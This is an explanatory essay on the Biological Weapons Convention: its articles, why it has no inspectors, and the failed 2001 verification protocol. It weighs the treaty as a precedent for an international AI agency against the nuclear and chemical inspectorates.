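# Biotechnology and the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for governing AI

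## What is the Biological Weapons Convention, and what would an AI agency be?

The Biological Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans its members from developing, making, keeping or giving anyone else biological weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, took effect on 26 March 1975, and was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear and chemical weapons each have an international agency that inspects sites and records, but no such agency exists for biological weapons.

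That gap is why the Convention comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Proposals for an international AI agency usually start from the nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, named it as a precedent when he testified before the US Senate in May 2023. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* opens with that testimony and warns against simple analogies. Other writers answer that AI has more in common with biotechnology. Both fields rest largely on knowledge, private firms do much of the work in both, and both are dual-use, meaning usable for peaceful and hostile purposes. If these writers are right, the closest precedent for an AI treaty is one with no body to verify compliance.

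### What the Convention forbids

Before 1972 the law covered only the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned gas warfare and, at Poland's suggestion, bacteriological warfare, but governments could still stockpile the weapons. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological …*, a legal note by the lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, traces how the wider ban came about. Negotiators had treated chemical and biological weapons as one problem and made little progress, so in 1971 they agreed to deal with biological weapons first. The Soviet Union and the United States put forward identical drafts on the same day in August, and the UN General Assembly approved the text that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. The treaty's fifteen articles together are barely half as long as a single article in the later treaty on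 chemical weapons.

In Article I, the parties (the states that have joined) undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, store or otherwise obtain microbes or toxins of kinds and in amounts "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Toxins are poisons that living things produce, or synthetic versions of them. Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example by making vaccines. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use these agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

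The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents by purpose and quantity rather than by listing them, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. For example, a laboratory that keeps a few vials of the bacterium that causes anthrax to test a vaccine complies with the treaty. A government that grows the same bacterium by the hundred litres, with no vaccine programme large enough to explain the amount, is in breach.

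A rule of this kind does not go out of date when the science advances. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, points out that the ban already covers the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, automated laboratories and even pathogens designed with AI, once someone turns them to hostile ends. The drafters could not have listed any of these in 1972. But somebody has to judge purpose. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*, an entry on a United Nations site about disaster risk, notes that any assessment of compliance depends partly on how one understands and applies the criterion, and that grey areas remain. Defensive research widens these grey areas because, to an outsider, it can look much like an attacker's work. As Tuzmukhamedov reads the text, research on protection against biological weapons is lawful, so a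 state may study a dangerous agent in order to defend itself against it.

The phrase "never in any circumstances" in Article I rules out retaliation, so a party that suffers a biological attack may not respond with biological weapons. The article does not explicitly ban the use of biological agents as weapons, but at later review conferences, which are held about every five years, the parties declared that using them for anything but peaceful purposes is in effect a violation.

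Article II requires each party to destroy any biological weapons it has or divert the material to peaceful purposes, but it doesn't require outside witnesses. Article III forbids transferring such weapons to anyone, and forbids helping a state, a group of states or an international organisation to obtain them. It was unclear whether the wording also forbade helping private groups. Security Council resolution 1540 removed that doubt in 2004 by requiring every state to deny such groups any support in obtaining these weapons and to outlaw their efforts to do so.

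Article IV requires each party to take whatever measures it needs to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Each government chooses its own measures, which can range from export controls to prison sentences. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, the Convention does not require members to set up a national authority for this purpose, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Since 2006, the parties have merely encouraged one another to name a contact person. Article IV is still important because no international body polices laboratories, so the Convention binds scientists and companies only through domestic law.

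A state that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter under Article V, in which the parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem. If that fails, Article VI allows a party to lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council, together with all the evidence it can find. The Council may then open an investigation, and the parties must cooperate with it. The accuser therefore has to bring evidence before anyone is sent to look for it. The five permanent members of the Council are all parties to the Convention and each has a veto, so any of them can block an inquiry into itself or an ally. Article VII, which covers assistance to a party endangered by a violation, also depends on the Council, which must first decide that the danger exists.

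Article X sets out what the parties gain in return for accepting the bans in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). They promise one another the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and agree not to hamper each other's economic or technological development. These commitments can conflict with the ban on transfers in Article III, because one government may see a fermenter as development aid while another sees it as help with a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as deeply contested in talks held in August 2026.

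Nearly every state has accepted these terms. UNODA counts 189 parties in 2026. Four more states have signed without ratifying (Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria), and four have done neither (Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel). Five of these eight are in the Middle East as defined in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological …* (2025), a paper by the treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, for a UN conference on ridding that region of weapons of mass destruction. Cost can hardly be the reason these eight states remain outside the treaty, since UNODA estimates that Israel's share of its budget would be 11,922 dollars and Chad's 64.

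### What the nuclear and chemical agencies can do

The Biological Weapons Convention lacks verification, a procedure agreed by the parties for gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its treaty obligations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements with AI in mind and shows how the nuclear and chemical agencies verify compliance.

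The IAEA dates from 1957 and had 178 member states when Wasil and colleagues wrote. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and verifies compliance with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which dates from the late 1960s. Its inspectors report to a 35-seat Board of Governors, with 13 seats reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The agency cannot impose penalties itself, but if the Board concludes that a state is breaking its obligations, it can take the case to the Security Council.

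The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the same job for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and now has 193 parties. Its founders modeled it on the IAEA. The OPCW oversees the destruction of stockpiles, carries out routine inspections and sends fact-finding missions when someone alleges a violation. A party that suspects another of a violation can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, puts the notice at no more than twelve hours.

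| | IAEA (nuclear) | OPCW (chemical) | The Convention (biological) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Yes, with a 35-seat Board of Governors | Yes, with a 41-seat Executive Council | None; a support unit of four people |
| Declarations that someone checks | Yes, on nuclear material and facilities | Yes, on weapons and relevant industry | No; parties file yearly reports, which no inspector checks |
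| Routine inspection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procedure for a suspected breach | Inspection, then a report to the Board, which can go to the Security Council | Fact-finding mission or challenge inspection, then the Executive Council and, in grave cases, the Security Council | Consultation, then a complaint to the Security Council |

All three paths in the bottom row of the table lead to the same place. Inspection does not free a treaty from great-power politics. In 2021, as Wasil recounts, the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights because of its chemical weapons, but Russia's support for Syria blocked anything tougher in the Security Council. Syria has since regained those rights, after the fall of the Assad government that had built the arsenal. Britain welcomed the step in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive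 Council*.

Inspectors don't always find violations first. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The agency could then go in, establish that Iran had broken its obligations, and report this in a form that other governments could act on. Sanctions followed, and a 2015 deal allowed much more intrusive inspection, though the United States left it in 2018. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the same kind of tip-off would have led to consultations, or to a complaint based on what the accuser already knew. The Convention therefore differs from similar treaties less in how it punishes violations than in how anyone would establish the facts.

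States are willing to join treaties that have inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has them, and it has slightly more parties than the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not.

### What an AI agency would do

An AI agency here means a proposed international body that would set rules for advanced AI, check compliance with them, or both. A few terms help explain what it might check. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data, not from rules written by a programmer. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text, images or other material through the program and adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the results are good. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it again. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access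 to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Compute is the processing power used to train or run models, or the hardware that supplies it, mainly specialised chips in large data centres.

The proposals vary widely in how much they would require of governments. Altman's comparison with the IAEA suggests an inspection agency. Wasil describes the usual version as an institution that would set safety standards, monitor whether developers meet them and spread the benefits of AI across countries. In some versions, the agency would track advanced chips and how their owners use them, much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

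Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international body should certify national regulators and leave the oversight of companies to them. The body would judge whether a country's rules and enforcement meet a common standard. Members could then refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries. Article IV of the Convention already requires each member to enforce the ban on biological weapons within its own territory, and this scheme would add an outside check on such national measures. Much of the inspection would move to the national level, where governments may find it easier to accept.

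A scientific panel would be a much more modest body. Lewis Ho and colleagues, also in 2023, proposed a commission that would help experts agree on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. Such a panel alone would not make rules or check compliance, so it is an AI agency only in a loose sense, and the Convention's troubles with inspection are not an argument against it.

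The joint laboratory would need more policing than any of the other proposed bodies. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, called his version the "Island", a single secure facility where an international team would do the research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has backed a "CERN for AI", after the European centre for particle physics. As Wasil points out, the plan works only if nobody does the same research elsewhere. That requires a ban and a way to detect secret projects, so the laboratory would need an inspectorate as well, even if the proposal doesn't include one.

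Wasil and colleagues conclude from their cases that any international AI agreement will probably need to be built on effective verification. They may well be right, but governments may not agree to it. Röhrlich observes that in the nuclear case states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. In 1972 states agreed to a biological weapons ban without inspectors, and they are still negotiating verification more than fifty years later. If AI resembles biotechnology, should we expect an AI treaty without inspectors?

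## In what ways is AI more like biotechnology than like nuclear technology?

A similarity between AI and biotechnology can help predict the shape of an AI treaty only if the shared feature helped cause the outcome for biological weapons, a ban without inspectors. If a feature of biotechnology made inspection harder to agree on or carry out, and AI has the same feature, then inspection will be harder for AI too, other things being equal.

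Dual use is not a reason to group AI with biotechnology rather than nuclear technology, because nuclear and chemical technology are also dual-use, and both have inspectors. Private ownership is not a much better reason, because the OPCW inspects privately owned chemical plants. The potential for catastrophe doesn't separate nuclear technology from biotechnology either, though it is a common argument for comparing AI to nuclear technology. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) bases that comparison on consequences rather than physics, since failures in both fields could be catastrophic and irreversible. A biological weapon could also kill on a huge scale, yet the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

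*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, gives a more exact account of dual use by separating two properties that the term usually conflates. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. When a weapon looks just like its civilian counterpart, states need much more monitoring to catch a violation.

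An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and strategy, applies both ideas to biotechnology. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. An inspector would therefore have to look closely, and would see many trade secrets in the process. But the article also attributes the convention's lack of an inspectorate to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. Even a perfect technical match between AI and biotechnology therefore wouldn't determine what governments will do.

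There is also only one Biological Weapons Convention, so nobody can check a supposed cause against similar cases. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and reports the same difficulty with nuclear precedents. She argues that even a loose analogy can be useful. Nuclear history supplies warnings from failed plans, examples of radical proposals that serious people once considered, and concepts such as deterrence. That is a good reason to read the history, but a forecast about inspectors needs a closer analogy.

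### Seven features compared

Much of the evidence for the comparison comes from writers who disagree about whether nuclear governance is a good model for governing AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) and *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) reject the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) defends it for frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models at any given time. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, genetic engineering, the internet and encryption. The last column of the table shows where AI is more like nuclear technology.

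| Feature | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology | AI | AI is closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Yes. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium | No. The anthrax bacterium lives in soil, and a small sample multiplies | Yes for training, which needs advanced chips; much less for running a finished model | Nuclear for training, biotechnology afterwards |
| Role of knowledge | Necessary but not enough. Soviet spies penetrated the wartime US bomb project, but Moscow still had to make its own plutonium | Large. The materials are common, so skill is the main hurdle | Large. Developers can learn from published methods and from models that others release | Biotechnology |
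| Number and kind of developers | Few, and mainly states. Ten have built nuclear weapons, according to Vermeer | Many. Universities, hospitals and companies all do the work | Mostly firms. In 2023 they built 51 notable models and governments built 2, by Klyman and Piliero's count | Biotechnology in kind, nuclear in number at the frontier |
| Cost of entry | High. Few states can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on an industrial scale | Fairly low. A fermenter is ordinary factory equipment | High at the frontier, where Belfield expected a training run to cost billions of dollars; low for downloading an older model | Nuclear at the frontier, biotechnology below it |
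| Overlap of peaceful and hostile use | Partial. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium | Nearly complete. One fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon | Nearly complete. A system that helps chemists find drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve poison | Biotechnology |
| Visibility from outside | High. Inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear material | Low. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look alike | High for the giant data centres that train frontier models; low for someone running a copy | Nuclear for training, biotechnology afterwards |
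| Perceived military value | Very high. Even one old bomb changes a country's standing | Disputed. The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union secretly built more | High, and greater as performance improves | Nuclear |

AI clearly resembles nuclear technology in only one row, perceived military value, and clearly resembles biotechnology in two, the role of knowledge and the overlap of uses. The other four rows are mixed, mostly because training a frontier model looks more like nuclear technology, while running or adapting a finished one looks more like biotechnology.

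National Defense University's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* points out that modern techniques lower the barriers to working in biotechnology, while the Convention binds only states. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls this wider access the "democratization of biotechnology" and lists managing its risks as an immediate priority, alongside strengthening the Convention's weak monitoring. An AI treaty would have the same gap between the governments that sign it and the companies and individuals who do the work.

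The row on overlapping uses is open to dispute. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, because a power station needs neither bomb-grade enrichment nor plutonium separated from spent fuel. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that are meant to keep those countries' programmes peaceful. Röhrlich thinks this account is too simple. She notes that most proliferation crises centred on disagreements about where the line was, and that the thresholds resulted from political, legal and technical negotiation. The line is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest, since France, for instance, separates plutonium from spent fuel to use in power stations.

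Nuclear negotiators could argue over physical limits, such as how far a country may enrich its uranium. The Convention's general purpose criterion depends on what biological agents are for, so an inspector would have no such number to measure. Similarly, the same AI model on the same chips may be doing innocent or hostile work, and the difference may lie only in what its user intends.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by the online magazine AI Frontiers, argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and that the first one transforms its position. AI's military value, they argue, rises gradually with performance, though they allow that superintelligence might change this. The table simplifies this difference. If they are right, a small violation of an AI treaty would bring only a small advantage, which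 might make imperfect inspection tolerable. The gradual rise would also leave negotiators without an obvious place to draw the line.

### Which critics actually point to biology?

Most critics of the nuclear model don't choose the biological one instead. Afina and Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that nuclear weapons depend on special materials with measurable signatures, whereas AI is software with widespread uses, so verification like the IAEA's would fail. They never mention the Convention, but they recommend studying several examples of biological regulation, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union's laboratory for genetically modified food, and the rules on human gene editing and embryo research. Their models for an international agency are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Telecommunication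 Union.

The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective, and can send inspectors into factories. Biotechnology therefore offers two very different precedents, a weapons treaty without inspections and national regulators with considerable power over products. Someone who accepts that AI resembles biotechnology could conclude that governments should license models.

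Klyman and Piliero call the Convention a model that may be feasible for the international control of AI, even without inspectors. They propose adding two things the Convention lacks, a system of tiers for laboratories of concern and separate agencies to authorise laboratories and to shut them down. They also want AI companies to assess risks before release, as scientists do before experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. But they draw as much on the law of outer space, a US–Soviet agreement about incidents at sea, and a 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal intellectual property by hacking as they do on biology. In each case, they argue, governments limited behaviour without trying to contain the technology.

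Wasil doubts an "IAEA for AI" because of enforcement and great-power politics, as in Iran and Syria. He adds that governments had a clearer shared sense of the danger when they created the IAEA than they have about AI. None of this depends on AI being software or on biology being hard to inspect, and he doesn't compare AI with biotechnology, so he belongs in neither camp. Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model much more firmly, but the examples they prefer are the FDA, civil aviation, telecommunications and the law of the sea.

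Vermeer thinks an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if dangerous AI turns out to need large resources and physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI turns out to be both dangerous and accessible, he thinks the governance of genetic engineering may be a better guide. The article in War on the Rocks describes frontier compute as sitting "uneasily between the cases", because a training cluster is a physical thing containing thousands of advanced chips.

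David Manheim criticized the comparison in a 2024 blog post, *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. He argued that pathogens attack bodies, which change little and are the subject of an enormous research effort, while AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, courts or politics. He also argued that biology had mandatory standards for reporting disease and handling pathogens, and an international ban on biological weapons, while AI had almost nothing comparable.

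These are real differences, but the first has little to do with whether an inspector could verify a treaty. A commenter on the post argued that a difference counts against an analogy only if it undermines the specific claim the analogy is meant to support. Manheim accepted that careful comparisons can be useful, but opposed the blanket claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. His point about standards matters here because inspectors need rules and records to check, and by his account AI had fewer of these than biology.

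### The case for treating AI like nuclear technology

The best reply to all the critics is that training frontier AI depends on scarce hardware. Belfield argues that such training requires huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, and that governments could therefore focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He finds the AI supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

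The trend in compute supports him. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-2 (2019). Belfield cites a projection that another jump of the same size is possible by 2030. A training run on that scale would use tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations supply, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. No university or start-up could raise that much, and the project would be hard to hide.

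Even Klyman and Piliero concede that AI and nuclear weapons have one fortunate similarity, which is that both depend on finite physical inputs. They say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute. Their objection is that once a developer releases a model openly, little can stop it from spreading, and many models just one generation behind the frontier are already free to download.

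Horowitz and Kahn go further and deny that chips are scarce in the way plutonium is. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the compute a developer needs. They add that slightly older open models may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, in which case restricting access to the most advanced models would achieve less than advocates hope.

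Belfield anticipates some of this. He writes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if larger training runs stopped bringing reliable improvement, if developers could not concentrate enough electricity in one place, or if algorithms or training across scattered sites improved significantly. So part of the disagreement is about facts that will become clearer with time. The two sides are also discussing different stages of a model's life. Belfield has strong evidence about training, but it doesn't answer the point about released models. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, acknowledge that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They also acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

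Having few manufacturers makes it easier to deny chips to a country through export controls, but inspectors would still need another way to find out what a country is doing with the chips it already has.

### Do people choose the analogy to fit the policy?

A sceptic might say that all of these comparisons are advocacy. Vermeer notes that people already use claims about what AI is like to justify proposals for governing it. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical regimes the strongest precedents for rules that demand enforceable commitments and technical inspections. Horowitz and Kahn, who favour bodies that set standards for widely available technology, worry that the nuclear comparison draws attention away from AI's economic and security benefits.

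The same precedent can serve opposite purposes. Klyman and Piliero treat the Convention as a feasible model, while Wasil and colleagues treat it as a warning about what happens without verification. Governments also present technologies in ways that suit their purposes. According to Röhrlich, President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which led to the IAEA, was partly an effort to legitimise a risky technology and turn public attention away from its military side.

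The objection is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any particular comparison is wrong. An advocate of inspection may still be right that chips can be counted. The causal test offers some protection because it depends on what kept inspectors out of the Convention. The evidence for that comes from diplomatic and technical history that was mostly over before anyone proposed an AI agency, so it is hard to adjust to suit a view about AI.

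### Features that could affect verification

The most promising explanation for why biological inspectors struggled is that peaceful and hostile work are hard to distinguish, since both use the same equipment. If so, AI inspectors may struggle for the same reason. The technology's integration into civilian industry could matter almost as much. Drug companies had processes to protect from inspectors, and AI companies have model weights, which a thief could use without repeating the training.

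The main reason to expect a different outcome with AI is that it depends on chips and data centres. Biology has no scarce input that inspectors could count and no equivalent of a five-gigawatt building. If that helped to defeat inspection, inspection is more likely to work for AI, at least while frontier training stays concentrated among a few companies. This advantage shrinks after training, because weights can multiply almost as microbes do, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training the model. Knowledge seems to affect how quickly a capability spreads more than whether inspectors can do their work.

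The perceived military value of biological weapons may also have mattered. The Nixon administration thought they had little military use and had given them up before it signed the Convention, so it had less reason to insist on verifying that other countries complied. Governments expect AI to be much more useful militarily, which gives them a stronger motive both to inspect their rivals and to keep inspectors out of their own laboratories.

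## Why does the Convention have no inspectors?

Governments have twice had the chance to give the Biological Weapons Convention inspectors. When they wrote the treaty, between 1968 and 1972, its main sponsors wanted a ban quickly and doubted that inspection could work. In 2001 governments had a draft verification agreement of more than 200 pages, but the United States rejected it. The reasons differed, so any lesson for AI depends on which episode it comes from.

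### A quick ban without inspection

On 6 August 1968 Britain proposed that the disarmament conference in Geneva consider chemical and biological weapons separately and conclude an early treaty on the biological ones. In their paper, which appears in the US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' hearing record *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), the British diplomats explained that countries disagreed about whether the Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered non-lethal gases such as tear gas. Some governments also thought they might need chemical weapons in a future war and would not give them up without adequate verification. A treaty on biological weapons looked easier because the British regarded their use in war as unproven and people found them even more abhorrent than gas.

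The British wrote that verification, in the sense disarmament negotiators normally gave the word, was "not possible". Doctors and vets need the same organisms that weapons would use, and anyone could grow them quickly and cheaply in an ordinary or makeshift laboratory. The British thought governments could either accept new obligations without strict verification or do nothing while the fear of these weapons grew.

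But the British, in the same sentence, also judged verification impossible for chemical weapons, which have had an international inspectorate since 1997. The expert view in 1968 therefore can't explain on its own why biological weapons still have no inspectors. Forty years later, *Bringing the CBW Conventions Closer Together* (Robinson, 2008) found Britain's reasons for separating the two "still not entirely clear", but suggested that governments might have banned neither without the split.

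The British, whose proposal started the Convention, suggested that a body of experts under the United Nations might investigate complaints if the accuser could first make a plausible case. They also wanted relevant research to be open to international investigation. The final treaty is weaker on compliance because it includes neither idea and leaves the accuser to complain to the Security Council.

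Meanwhile the United States was reviewing its own weapons. After the review, President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the country would give up biological weapons altogether, limit its biological research to defence, and support the draft treaty that Britain had proposed that July. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) instructed officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare", so that the bureaucracy would treat the two kinds of weapon separately.

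The decision rested partly on doubts about the weapons' military value. The biologist Matthew Meselson told the Senate hearing that planners did not generally consider biological agents for battlefield use because symptoms would take between one and a few days to appear. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a draft study that government officials wrote for the review, makes a similar point and adds that the agents were hard to confine. *Hypocrisy about biological weapons* (Power, 2003), a newspaper commentary, reports that Nixon privately agreed that the weapons had little military use for the United States.

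American tests suggested that biological weapons could work. Robinson describes trials in the Pacific in 1964 in which a single aircraft reportedly spread enough bacteria to infect caged monkeys over nearly 5,000 square kilometres. But the United States already had nuclear weapons, and a slow, unpredictable way of attacking a city added little to them.

The Soviet Union at first wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed this proposal with the US Secretary of State in 1969. In March 1971 the Soviet government and its allies proposed a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. By August, the Soviet Union and the United States had agreed on a text. Britain refused to sponsor it and, with Canada,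 asked for changes, according to newspaper headlines listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. But by the end of September, Britain had joined eleven other countries in sponsoring a revised version.

Both superpowers could accept this bargain. The United States gave up only weapons it had already renounced, so it had little reason to insist on inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, didn't have to admit any, and went on to expand its own programme in secret. Countries that had wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time got a promise, in Article IX, of further negotiations on them. Leaving out inspection made the treaty quick to conclude, but it also let a government that meant to cheat sign with little risk of being caught.

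### Why governments tried again

Interest in verification revived in the early 1990s. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, its biological weapons programme became an international concern, and in 1992 President Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had done offensive biological work. At the same time, diplomats were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which included a full inspection system, so an unverified ban no longer looked like the best achievable.

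Kenneth Ward was deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001. In *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004), he writes that at the Convention's 1991 review conference the United States blocked proposals to negotiate a verification agreement, because it thought no international body could verify compliance. It agreed only to a technical study by a group of government experts known as VEREX. In 1993 these experts reported on 21 possible measures and concluded that some combinations of them would strengthen the Convention.

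The protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 came from the Ad Hoc Group, which the parties set up at a special conference in September 1994 to negotiate a legally binding agreement. People sometimes attribute the text to VEREX, a separate body that finished its work in 1993 and produced a report rather than a treaty.

Robinson gives a reason to be cautious about the American technical objections. Botulinum toxin, a poison that bacteria make, falls under both the chemical and the biological treaties. Britain wanted to add it to the lists of chemicals that the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, routinely controls. The United States opposed this, and Robinson reports that one of its main private arguments was that listing the toxin might undermine its claim that nobody could verify the Biological Weapons Convention. If he is right, the United States was protecting that claim as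 a policy position as well as making a technical judgement.

American policy changed under President Clinton. His administration still thought full verification was unachievable, but it believed a protocol could deter some violations by making biological work more open. This change in policy was enough for talks to begin in 1995.

### What the negotiators wanted

The Ad Hoc Group's mandate had four parts: measures to promote compliance, confidence-building measures, definitions of terms, and the peaceful cooperation promised in Article X. Western governments cared mainly about compliance. They accepted the rest because the conference decided by consensus and other countries would not agree to a mandate that covered only compliance.

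Russia had insisted on definitions, proposing them for more than a dozen terms in the Convention, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". It also proposed threshold quantities for dangerous agents, and a facility that held less than the threshold would count as compliant. This would have weakened the general purpose criterion, because a government could have lawfully developed a weapon if it kept its stocks small. Ward suspects that Russia wanted legal cover for ongoing weapons work. He recalls a Canadian delegate asking whether the Soviet Union had broken the Convention simply because it did not know what the words meant.

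Many developing countries cared most about Article X and wanted binding promises of aid, including help to build laboratories and vaccine plants. Some, led by Iran, India, Pakistan and China, also wanted to abolish the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials. Western governments defended these controls under Article III, while countries that had been denied export licences objected to them under Article X.

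By 1997 the delegates were working from a draft they called the rolling text, with square brackets around any wording they had not agreed. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) counts more than 1,000 pairs of brackets in the last version, which ran to 343 pages. On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to break the deadlock with his own 218-page compromise, the composite text.

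### What the protocol contained

Under the composite text, each country would have declared its biodefence work and certain other activities, such as research on agents listed as especially dangerous. Officials from a new international organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites to encourage openness. They could also have visited to clear up questions about a declaration, or to give technical help to a country that asked for it.

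Investigations were separate and more serious. A country that suspected another of a violation could have requested one at a particular laboratory or factory, or in the field after an alleged attack or suspicious outbreak of disease. The new organisation's Executive Council would have had a say in whether to proceed. Delegates nicknamed the organisation the OPBW, after the OPCW.

Even this would have been weaker than the OPCW's system. The European Union wanted random visits to check whether declarations were accurate, as inspectors do for chemicals. The United States eventually accepted random visits, but only to promote openness, not to check declarations. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the talks as diplomats, note that by the end most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification" and spoke of "enhancing confidence" in compliance.

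### The American objections and the replies to them

On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the composite text, even with changes. USINFO, a State Department information service, published the full speech as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley's main objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. The United States alone had thousands of facilities that could be relevant to the Convention, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. A declaration could therefore cover only an almost arbitrary selection of them, and random visits would reach only a fraction of those. Most visits would also take place in the countries least likely to be making weapons, because most biological work is done there. His government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and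 had concluded that even these would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

Defenders of the protocol didn't claim that it would catch every cheat. James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the Geneva disarmament conference, had told a House subcommittee two weeks earlier that the protocol had clear imperfections but that completing it would make the United States safer (USINFO, 2001). The Clinton administration had reasoned similarly. Mahley's point about sampling is also stronger against random visits than against investigations, because in an investigation the accuser chooses the site.

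An investigation might still find nothing. Ward points out that equipment in a single room could produce enough of an agent for a devastating attack, and that a government could keep no stockpile and convert a legitimate factory within days of deciding to use the weapons. So Mahley was probably right that the protocol would have missed a careful violator. Neither side had a way to measure how many governments the risk of a visit would have deterred.

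The second objection concerned biodefence. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so Mahley thought it had the most to lose. A declaration detailed enough to cover all this work would have exposed sensitive information, presumably including which agents the country could not yet defend against. A less detailed declaration would have left gaps in which another government could hide a weapons programme.

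However, Mahley himself conceded that the composite text would have required far less than some countries wanted and included several protections the United States had demanded. The parties were also already supposed to cover biodefence in their yearly reports. A protocol that exempted defensive research would have left governments unsure about the laboratories that worried them most.

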